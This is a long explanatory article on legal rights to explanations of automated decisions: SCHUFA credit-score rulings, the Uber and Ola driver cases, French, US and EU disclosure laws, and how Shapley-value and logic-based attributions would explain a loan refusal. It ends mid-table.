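The BGH ruled on the subject again on 21 October 2026, in four cases with almost identical reasons (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the letters listed the stored data and all the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, with a probability of payment for each score and a risk rating for each type of data.

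SCHUFA sorts its data into broad types:

- general data, such as date of birth, sex and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- credit use, such as the amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- in some circumstances, address data

A claimant could therefore see that SCHUFA rated her credit activity, for example, as a high risk, but not how it had arrived at that rating or whether the rating had much effect on her score. The parties also disagreed about how much each type of data contributed to the scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants wanted to see the procedure behind the tables.

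In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden decided largely in favour of the claimants against SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes the ruling as imposing an almost blanket duty to disclose the weights of the criteria. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set aside the parts of the ruling that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. A person can demand the deeper explanation only for a score that was decisive for a contract, so the Dresden court has to examine each score separately.

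SCHUFA won the appeals, but the BGH rejected much of its argument. According to Rijo, the court held that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another, although the BGH had protected these weights in 2014. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret, because the court did not accept that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm.

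The BGH also made proof easier for consumers. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the person down shortly afterwards, courts must presume that the score was the reason. SCHUFA then has to show otherwise, for example that a bank acted on the defaults themselves or on a low income. This solution is close to the one in Bayreuth. In its written reasons, the BGH names six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

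Press reports on the day of the ruling differed mainly in which part of it they put first. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reported a decision in favour of the data collectors, while Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reported that SCHUFA did not have to provide more information for the time being and that consumers were in a stronger position on evidence.

The BGH requires a less detailed explanation than the one in Bayreuth. A lender that followed the BGH would have to tell the applicant with 480 points that it rated her payment record as poor and her credit history as short, and that the payment record counted five times as much. She would then understand her score fairly well. But she might not learn that a single default lowers her score as much as two, and so might try to get one of them deleted. The Bayreuth letter would not state this explicitly either, though its combined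 figure for both defaults would give her a hint.

The BGH found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, and the claimants must rewrite them before the Dresden court hears the cases again. Any demand for "the logic involved" faces this practical difficulty, because a court must be able to enforce its order and a claimant who has never seen the system can hardly specify what is missing. The Bayreuth court avoided the problem by defining the output as a number for each item.

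The BGH also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score". SCHUFA calculates this percentage only for people who ask about themselves, and companies do not receive it, so it is hard to see how it could have decided any contract. The doubt is logical, but it means SCHUFA may never have to explain the figure that a person is most likely to know about.

Hubrig objects to the whole approach. On this reading of the judgments, people can find out how the scoring works only after they have lost the loan or the flat, which turns a right of democratic control into a means of limiting damage. The BGH does offer little help to someone who wants to check her score before applying for a mortgage, but the wording of the GDPR supports the court. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" where an automated decision under Article 22 exists, which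 leaves room for a wider duty but does not create one.

The judgments concern letters from 2023 and a scoring model that SCHUFA is already replacing, but they also matter for future cases. A new scoring provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, but the BGH interpreted the GDPR, which also applies to other companies' scores.

### Austria wants a decision first

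Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) had reached a similar position by June 2026, but without the help on proof. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit agency. The company might use a score to decide whether a customer could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. In April 2021, the man asked the agency for his data. The data protection authority found that the agency owed him information about the logic of its scoring, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed.

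The agency complained that it was supposed to explain itself because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and annulled the lower court's ruling. The lower court had found that the company *could* refuse customers in this way, but not that it had refused this man anything. That possibility is not enough, because the right covers only a score that underlies a specific decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already held this in December 2025 and repeated it in later cases.

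More than five years after his request, the man still had no explanation. A German court could presume a link between his score and a refusal if he could show that he had been refused. That may be difficult in online retail, where a shop can leave payment by invoice off the list of options and the customer may never realise that anyone made a decision.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Credit agencies produce a single score, but the Dutch cases involved several kinds of decisions. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how software set their fares, allocated rides and cut off their accounts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three of these cases on 4 April 2023, almost two years before the Court of Justice interpreted the provision.

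One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that any human involvement Uber had shown was little more than symbolic. This finding determined whether Uber owed an explanation, but not what the explanation should contain.

The court followed the EU regulators' guidelines on what the companies had to disclose. They did not have to hand over the algorithm, but they had to tell drivers the factors and their weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. For Uber, this included its use of drivers' data to set fares and match drivers with passengers. For Ola, it included the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it used in allocating rides. The court rejected the trade-secret argument as disproportionate, given the effect of an unexplained dismissal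 on a driver.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber still had not properly explained the deactivation of two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties. A company with a duty to state factors and weights can still send a vague explanation and claim to have complied, and someone then has to go back to court.

The much larger fine of 2026 is separate from these orders. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when their ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were deactivated.

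The authority found that Uber had breached the ban on fully automated decisions. Even a perfect explanation would not have cured this breach, because the problem was the lack of human involvement. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about automated decision-making. But a general notice under Article 13 does not explain why a particular driver lost his account. The authority set a single fine for both breaches, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the lack of information. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

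### The orders compared

| Who decided, and when | Company | What the company must disclose | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGH, January 2014 | SCHUFA | The personal data that went into the score | No weights, formula or comparison groups |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Uber and Ola | How automated decisions affected drivers' accounts, fares and rides | Factors and their weight, without the algorithm |
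| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | SCHUFA | Each of 34 scores, the data used, and the score without each item | Every item of data, with similar items grouped if they change nothing singly |
| Dresden Higher Regional Court, October 2025 | SCHUFA | The weights of the criteria, almost across the board | Set aside in October 2026 |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof, June 2026 | An Austrian credit agency | Nothing, until a court finds that a specific decision relied on the score | None |
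| Dutch data protection authority, 2026 | Uber | No individual explanations; a fine, partly for poor general notices | None; Uber has appealed |
| BGH, October 2026 | SCHUFA | For decisive scores, how it rated the data and weighed the ratings | Each type of data; Dresden must still decide the individual claims |

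## Which other laws ask for the full list, and which for the main reasons?

The GDPR leaves courts and regulators to decide how much an explanation must contain, but several other laws are more specific. A French public body that bases a decision on an algorithm must disclose the data, parameters and operations to the person concerned on request. An American lender can usually meet its duty to explain a decision with four short phrases or fewer. Most newer laws fall between these two, and some require all of the data but only the main reasons.

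### France's rule for public bodies

France introduced its rule in the Digital Republic Act of October 2016. Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration covers individual decisions that a public body bases on algorithmic processing. The body must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. The person concerned can then ask for the rules that define the processing and the main features of how the body applied them.

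A decree lists what the answer must contain. Under the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), which added Article R. 311-3-1-2 to the code, the public body must provide in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation
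- the operations that the processing carried out

If the lender in the earlier example were a French public body, it would have to tell the applicant that it used two payment defaults and a short credit history, and where it got them. It would also have to disclose the deductions of 100 and 20 points and the operations, which would include starting from 600 and, if the software also made the refusal, comparing the result with the cutoff of 550. She could then check the whole calculation herself. The court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK similar information, along with other people's scores.

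The duty does not bind private companies. A public body has to explain only if the person asks, and it may withhold secrets protected by law. If it does not reply within a month, the law treats its silence as a refusal. The body must give weights only "where applicable", because some rules have none. For example, a rule that rejects everyone under 18 has a parameter but nothing to weigh. In webinar slides on these obligations, Etalab (2020), the French state's data office, left out "where applicable" and listed the parameters and their weighting.

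Wholly automated decisions are subject to stricter rules. Article 47 of the French data protection act requires the controller to have sufficient command of the algorithm and any changes to it to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to the person. Since 1 July 2020, such a decision has been void if it does not include the notice that an algorithm was involved.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, upheld this system in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), citing two restrictions. A public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if explaining how it works would reveal a protected secret. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval. A model that developers train once, check and then leave unchanged would probably still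 be allowed.

The French rule for public bodies is stricter about secrecy than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a court or authority may let a company keep part of its method secret, whereas a French public body that wants to do so has to involve a human in the decision.

### Do French public bodies comply?

The available evidence suggests that French public bodies often do not give the personal explanation that the decree describes. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, describe a 2023 test in which researchers in Créteil asked about 14 algorithms, ranging from the one in a metro turnstile to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six requests received an answer on the substance, and five of those answers were refusals. In the sixth, Pôle emploi, the public employment service, supplied the source code of a tool for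 prioritising jobseekers' emails, which is not a personal explanation.

Fourteen requests is a small sample, and some went to private companies, which the French code does not cover. Ducros and colleagues also collected 163 court decisions from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone relied on Article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands that people repay money they had allegedly received by mistake. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90 per cent of the cases.

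France's family benefit offices use a risk score to choose which recipients to inspect. The claimants argued that the repayment demands were unlawful because they did not mention an algorithm. Only the administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise accepted this argument, in December 2022. The other courts nearly always rejected it, generally because the algorithm had only selected the person for inspection and an official had then decided on the repayment. In five judgments, the courts even criticised claimants for not proving that an algorithm was involved, which is hard to do when the authority has left out the notice that one was used.

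One success in 163 cases is limited evidence about explanations, because the claimants were using the missing notice as one argument among several for cancelling a debt, and only one case was about a refusal to hand over documents. But the notice tells people that there is something to ask for. The French Senate added it against the government's wishes because it feared that the right of access would otherwise have no practical effect.

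Ducros and colleagues are cautious about using the SCHUFA judgment to support these claimants. The Court of Justice treated a score as a decision even though a bank acted on it afterwards, but it did not treat the score and the bank's refusal as a single decision. A French claimant may therefore do better to challenge the selection for inspection as a decision in its own right.

### Italy's knowable algorithm

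Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed a similar duty without a detailed statute. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts, and it sent some to distant provinces for no apparent reason. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, the court held that such an algorithm must be "knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out who designed it, how it was developed, how it reaches decisions, which priorities it applies and which data count as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.

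In December 2019 the court confirmed this in three further judgments (8472, 8473 and 8474). It also held that software suppliers cannot rely on confidentiality, because a company that provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

The Italian duty mainly concerns the rule the software follows. A teacher would learn how the software ranks preferences and seniority, but the court did not require a separate figure for each factor's effect on her posting. If the assignment rule is fixed, she might be able to work out those effects if she also knew the other teachers' data. Italy added the principle to its public procurement code in 2023, giving businesses a right to meaningful information about the logic used, a phrase close to the GDPR's.

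### Principal reasons in American credit law

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for an adverse action, such as refusing a loan or closing an account. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to indicate "the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The duty is the same whether a person or a computer decides.

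The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough.

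The lender has less freedom over which reasons it gives. The reasons must be factors that its system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If the lender scores applications first and staff then review those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage she failed.

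A lender that uses a scoring system can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The CFPB describes using either the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing minimum or the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. Lenders may use other methods that give substantially similar results.

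The two comparisons can produce different letters for the applicant with 480 points. The lowest passing score anyone can get from her lender is 580, and everyone with that score has a short credit history and no defaults. Suppose that 30 per cent of all applicants have a default and half have a short history.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | How far she falls below it | Average of all applicants | How far she falls below it |
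|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | −100 | 0 | 100 | −30 | 70 |
| Credit history | −20 | −20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

If the lender compares her with people who just passed, she falls short only on payment defaults, so it has one reason to give. If it compares her with everybody, she falls short on both factors, and it could add her short credit history as a second reason, even though that factor could not have changed the refusal. The lender decides whether a gap of 10 points makes the history a "principal" reason, because neither the regulation nor the commentary sets a threshold.

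The comparison with those who just passed seems better for someone who wants to know why she was refused, since it measures her against people who got the loan. Both comparisons are lawful, though, and attribution methods in general have the problem that their results depend on the chosen reference case. The lender can also explain her refusal more simply, because any default leads to refusal under its rules, and the commentary requires lenders to disclose any single factor that automatically leads to refusal.

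### Four factors for the score

A second American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers credit scores and the agencies that supply data for them. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines "key factors" broadly, as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score", in order of importance. But it limits the number disclosed to four, with a fifth allowed if it is the number of enquiries that companies have made about the person.

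Even without the cap, this would not be a complete attribution, because it covers only the factors that lowered the score and ranks them without showing how many points each one took off. The act requires much fuller disclosure of data. A credit agency must disclose all the information in a person's file on request, although this duty does not cover scores and other risk predictors.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m* requires a company that takes adverse action based on a credit report to disclose any credit score it used, together with the key factors. This applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Sending the key factors does not fulfill a lender's duty under ECOA, because the reasons for a low score may not be the reasons for a refusal. The applicant in the example could therefore receive a list of factors for her score that includes her short credit history, and a statement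 of reasons for her refusal that mentions only the defaults. In European law, both disclosures have to be derived from a single phrase.

### Two circulars that the CFPB withdrew

By the 2020s lenders were using models that their own staff could not easily explain. The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this was no defence, and that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau noted that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, so a lender that uses these methods must be able to check their accuracy. That may be impossible for some opaque models.

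As with the French rule on secret algorithms, an organisation that cannot produce the required explanation has to change how it decides, even though one law requires an almost full explanation and the other requires a few reasons.

The CFPB addressed explanations that are short but too vague in another circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Regulation B comes with sample forms on which lenders can tick common reasons, and the CFPB warned them not to tick the closest one if it was not the real reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the lender's duty. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

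The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars under that date. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not question their content in its notice, but said its policy was now not to issue such guidance. The circulars themselves had never imposed legal duties. The act, the regulation and the commentary they relied on remain, so a lender that treated the withdrawal as permission to send vague letters would be taking a risk, although it may have less reason to fear the bureau.

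The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the American law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. However, one makes the statement less useful for some people, because the regulation no longer recognises disparate-impact claims. Such claims allege that a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant who learns that her profession counted against her may therefore find it harder to act on that information.

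### The EU's newer laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, including recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

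The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment to the act postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. It is less clear whether this also delays Article 86, which is in a separate chapter with the other remedies. A company could argue that it does, because no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until the classification rules apply.

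The date may not matter much for refused borrowers. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) already provides it for credit scoring. Under Article 18(8) of the directive, consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation when their creditworthiness is assessed using automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the processing's logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision. Member states have had to apply their national rules under the directive since 20 November 2026.

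The directive does not require the lender to list every factor. Górski would want the explanation to justify the decision in legal terms as well, because telling a man that his age contributed 40 per cent to his rejection does not tell him whether the lender was allowed to consider it. That goes further than the wording of Article 18(8), which concerns how the assessment worked. But the directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and a borrower who wants to invoke that limit needs to know which factors the lender used.

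The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through apps such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must disclose the categories of data that their automated systems take into account, but only the "main parameters" and their relative importance. Workers can also demand an explanation of a particular decision, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends their account or refuses to pay them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ordered similar disclosures from Uber and Ola in 2023. The directive also applies where software only supports a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid these duties by adding a nominal reviewer.

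### Quebec, California and Colorado

Quebec's law most clearly separates the data used from the reasons for a decision. Section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing. On request, the business must tell the person which personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The applicant in the example would learn that the lender used the defaults and her credit history, but the lender could name the defaults as the only principal factor. She could then ask the lender to correct any mistakes in the data. This explanation is still short, and it helps someone looking for an error more than four reasons would.

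California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output in the decision. The explanation must let them understand how the system processed their information. It may include the parameters that produced the output, but the rules don't require a full list. California's privacy act exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so many people refused loans will still depend on ECOA.

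Colorado's legislature has changed how much it requires. Its AI act of 2024 provided for a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, the degree and manner in which the system contributed, and the type and sources of the data. Apart from the principal reasons, these items closely resemble those in the French decree. The legislature then amended the act through SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) says that banks will have to disclose that they use AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

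Showing all the data is demanding for a lender whose model uses hundreds of items, but it does not reveal which items mattered. Colorado's Department of Law has also clarified who is covered by adopting rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### Does any law demand a complete attribution?

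The table puts the laws in rough order, from the fullest account to the shortest.

| Law | Who must explain | What they must provide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Articles L. 311-3-1 and R. 311-3-1-2 | Public bodies | Data and sources, parameters with any weighting as applied to the person, operations | In force, but apparently often ignored |
| Italy, Council of State rulings of 2019 | Public bodies | The rule, its priorities and the relevant data | Established case law |
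| Quebec, section 12.1 | Businesses | The personal information used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Banks, among others | All data the AI used to deny a loan or account | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Main parameters and their relative importance, with written reasons for serious decisions | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
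| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses covered by the state's privacy act | The logic and how the business used the output | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders | Logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Applies since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using high-risk AI | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date open to argument |
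| ECOA and Regulation B | Lenders | Specific principal reasons, normally no more than four | In force, with the circulars withdrawn |
| FCRA | Credit agencies and users of credit reports | For scores, up to four key factors, or five with enquiries | In force |

None of these laws requires a complete attribution in the strict sense, with a figure for every factor. The French decree comes closest, and it is the most likely candidate for the law that Molnar had in mind but did not name. For a score that adds and subtracts points, the decree leads to a complete attribution in practice, because the weights applied to the person are the factors' contributions.

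That is no longer true once the effect of one factor depends on the others. A public body could then disclose every item of data, every parameter and every operation without telling the person how much her credit history had counted against her. Someone would have to calculate that, and the decree does not prescribe a method.

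## How would a complete attribution be calculated?

In the earlier example, the lender's deductions do not show how much each item contributed to the applicant's score, because a second payment default does not lower the score further once the first is on file. Somebody has to calculate the contributions, even though the whole model can be described in two sentences.

### Leaving out one factor at a time

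The obvious way to measure a factor's contribution is to remove it, keep the rest of the file unchanged, and see how far the score moves. That change in score is the leave-one-out effect. For the applicant with 480 points, the effect is 0 for each default and 20 for the short history.

Someone with no defaults and a long history scores 600, which is 120 points more than the applicant. The leave-one-out effects account for only 20 of those points, all from her short history, which could not have changed the refusal. The other 100 points come from her two defaults. Removing both raises her score to 580, but the loss is overdetermined, so removing only one leaves her score unchanged.

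Adding each item alone to a clean file doesn't work either. Each default lowers the score by 100 points and the short history lowers it by 20, so the effects add up to 220 points, nearly twice the actual gap.

The Bayreuth order against SCHUFA avoids the problem by removing similar items together, but someone must first decide which items are similar. A general method needs a rule that handles any overlap, including overlap that nobody has noticed.

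### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, in which players achieve something together. When the rule is used to explain a decision, the players are the factors. The proceeds are the difference between the person's score and the score of a reference case, which is the real or average applicant the lender compares her with.

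Suppose the reference case is the clean file with 600 points. The lender changes it into the applicant's file one fact at a time and records how many points each change lowers the score. The drop for each fact depends on the order of the changes, so the lender averages it over all six orders.

| Order in which the lender adds the facts | First default | Second default | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
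| First default, second default, history | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| First default, history, second default | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Second default, first default, history | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Second default, history, first default | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| History, first default, second default | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| History, second default, first default | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| **Average points lost** | **50** | **50** | **20** |

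Each default comes first in half of the orders, and whichever comes first gets all 100 points, so each averages 50 points. The averages for all the factors are the Shapley values, and they add up to 120.

With many factors it is easier to go through groups than orders. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain *i*, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the number of points lost when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference case's values. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before *i* in a random order.

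The first default can be added to four groups. It lowers the score by 100 points when added to the empty group, which has a weight of 1/3, and by 100 when added to the group containing only the short history, which has a weight of 1/6. It doesn't change the score when added to either of the two groups that already contain the second default. The weighted sum is 100/3 + 100/6 = 50, as before.

The averaging may look arbitrary, but Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) lists under their usual names:

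- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference from the reference case. Leave-one-out effects fail this condition.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that make the same difference to every group receive the same amount, as the two defaults do.
- **Dummy:** a factor that makes no difference to any group receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if a lender adds the scores of two models together, each factor's contributions add up in the same way.

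Anyone who accepts the four conditions has to accept 50, 50 and 20, but whether the conditions suit explanations is a separate question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that using Shapley values to measure importance leads to mathematical problems. According to Bilodeau and co-authors, whose own results come up below, the paper gives simple examples where the values disagree with human intuition.

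The loan example has this kind of problem, because the lender's model deducts either 100 points or nothing, never 50. If the applicant reads the figures as the gain from fixing each item, she will think that deleting one default and building a longer history would bring her to 480 + 50 + 20 = 550, exactly enough for the loan, when her score would actually be 500.

The figures also depend on how the lender divides up the data. If it records "at least one default" as a single entry, that entry receives 100 points and the short history receives 20. If it lists every default separately and an applicant has six, each default receives about 17 points, and the short history ranks first. A letter that named only the largest contribution would then give the applicant the wrong reason for the refusal.

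### Compared with whom?

The clean file is only one possible reference case. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has one default, a long history and a score of 500. The gap is now 20 points. The first default contributes nothing because both people have one. The second also contributes nothing, because it never lowers a score that a first default has already lowered. The short history is therefore assigned all 20 points, and neither default appears in the explanation.

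Both sets of figures are correct. The first explains why she scored less than a person with a clean file, and the second why she scored less than a person with one default. But the second would be a very poor answer to a refused applicant, since the lender would have refused the person with one default too.

The reference can also be an average. The comparison under American credit law assumed that 30 per cent of applicants have a default and half have a short history, which makes the average score 560. The applicant is 80 points below that. If the lender treats the defaults as a single entry, they account for 70 of those points and the short history for 10. The CFPB's method, which subtracts the average points for each factor from the applicant's points, gives the same figures. When a model adds up separate items, this subtraction gives the Shapley values, so a lender that follows the CFPB's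 method already calculates them without using the Shapley formula.

Using the average as the reference makes common disadvantages look small. If nine out of ten applicants had a short history, hers would account for only 2 points, although the model still deducts 20. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a similar example and do not consider this a flaw, because a value further from the average does more to explain why a result is unusual. That is reasonable for someone studying outliers, but an applicant who wants to know how many points she lost for her short history needs the 20-point figure.

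### Explaining the refusal instead of the score

The same method works for the decision itself. The result is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the clean file is the reference. In every order, the outcome changes from approval to refusal when the first of the two defaults is added, and adding the short history never changes it. Each default comes before the other in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2, and the short history receives 0.

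This seems the best use of the Shapley value in the example. Under the leave-one-out test, nothing had influenced the refusal, whereas these figures include both defaults and exclude the irrelevant item. They also depend on the cutoff, although it is not a factor and is not listed. If the lender refused everyone below 590, any one of the three items would be enough to cause a refusal, and each would receive a third.

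### A factor that the model does not use

The lender has the applicant's address on file but does not feed it to the model, so one would expect a sound method to give the address an attribution of zero. The attribution is zero when the reference is a single person. When the reference is an average, the attribution depends on how the lender fills in the factors it has not yet added.

In an extreme case, the model deducts 100 points from 600 for a default and considers nothing else. Half of all applicants have a default and live in the east of the city, while the other half have none and live in the west. The average score is 550. An applicant from the east with a default scores 500, so there are 50 points below the average to explain.

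The lender can fill in missing factors using values from all applicants, regardless of what it already knows about this one. Statisticians call this the marginal version. Adding her address then changes nothing, because the lender still fills in her default history from all applicants, half of whom have a default. The address receives 0 and the default receives 50.

In the conditional version, the lender fills in missing factors only from applicants who resemble her on the factors it already knows. Once it knows that she lives in the east, it can infer the default, so the expected score immediately drops to 500. The method credits this 50-point drop to whichever of the two factors comes first, and averaging over both orders gives each 25 points. The address receives half of the attribution even though the model did not use it to calculate the score.

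Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it by the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version should have been the definition, because someone who asks how an input affects a program wants to know what happens when only that input changes, which is what the marginal version measures.

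If an applicant asks whether the lender used her address, and it did not, zero is surely the right answer. But if she suspects that the lender uses another factor as a stand-in for her neighbourhood, a zero could falsely reassure her. The conditional version would give the address a nonzero value, but that value would be the same whether or not the link between the address and the other factor was harmless, so she would do better to ask for a separate test for discrimination. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which also counts a factor's indirect influence through other factors. To use it, the lender needs to know how the factors affect one another in reality.

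The marginal version also has a weakness, because the lender in the example has to score people from the east without a default, and no such people exist. Molnar (2022) warns in the dissertation *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* that when factors are correlated, many explanation methods create cases unlike anything in the training data, some of them physically impossible. A model's output for such cases may mean very little.

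These figures measure how each input affects the score, not what would happen if the applicant changed her life. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true characteristics from the inputs entered into the program, and they treat only the inputs as causes of the output. A contribution of 50 points for a default doesn't mean that the default makes her less likely to repay, or that paying the debt now would remove the entry. If she moved to the west, her rent and perhaps her job would change as well, and the attribution doesn't account for those changes.

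### Facts that guarantee the result

Another approach, from logic, identifies which facts are relevant without giving them points. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) look for sets of facts that guarantee a result whatever the other facts are, with every fact in the set needed for that guarantee. They call each such set an abductive explanation. A fact is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

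The applicant's refusal has two such sets, the first default alone and the second default alone. Her credit history belongs to neither, so it is irrelevant. The lender could write, "Either of your two defaults was enough for a refusal, whatever else was in your file." This explanation is short and exact, and does not depend on a reference case.

Larger sets of facts are needed to guarantee the score of 480. Either default guarantees it when combined with the short history, so all three items are relevant. A score with hundreds of inputs might need dozens of facts to guarantee the exact figure, so the approach is better suited to decisions than to scores.

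The counterpart, called a contrastive explanation, is a smallest set of facts that would allow a different result if they changed. For the refusal, that set is both defaults together, as in the counterfactual explanation she received earlier. A lender that has found all the sets of either kind can work out all the sets of the other.

For this applicant, the logical approach and the Shapley values for the refusal agree on which factors matter, but they do not always agree. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small model in which they disagree. With its numbers multiplied by 100, the model could represent an odd lender that gives 100 points to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, a homeowner gets 150 points and anyone else gets −50.

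An applicant with a guarantor and a home scores 100. The guarantor alone guarantees that score, and her home makes no difference to it. But if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 75, and the Shapley values divide the remaining 25 points as follows:

| Order | Guarantor | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor first | 75 to 100: +25 | no change: 0 |
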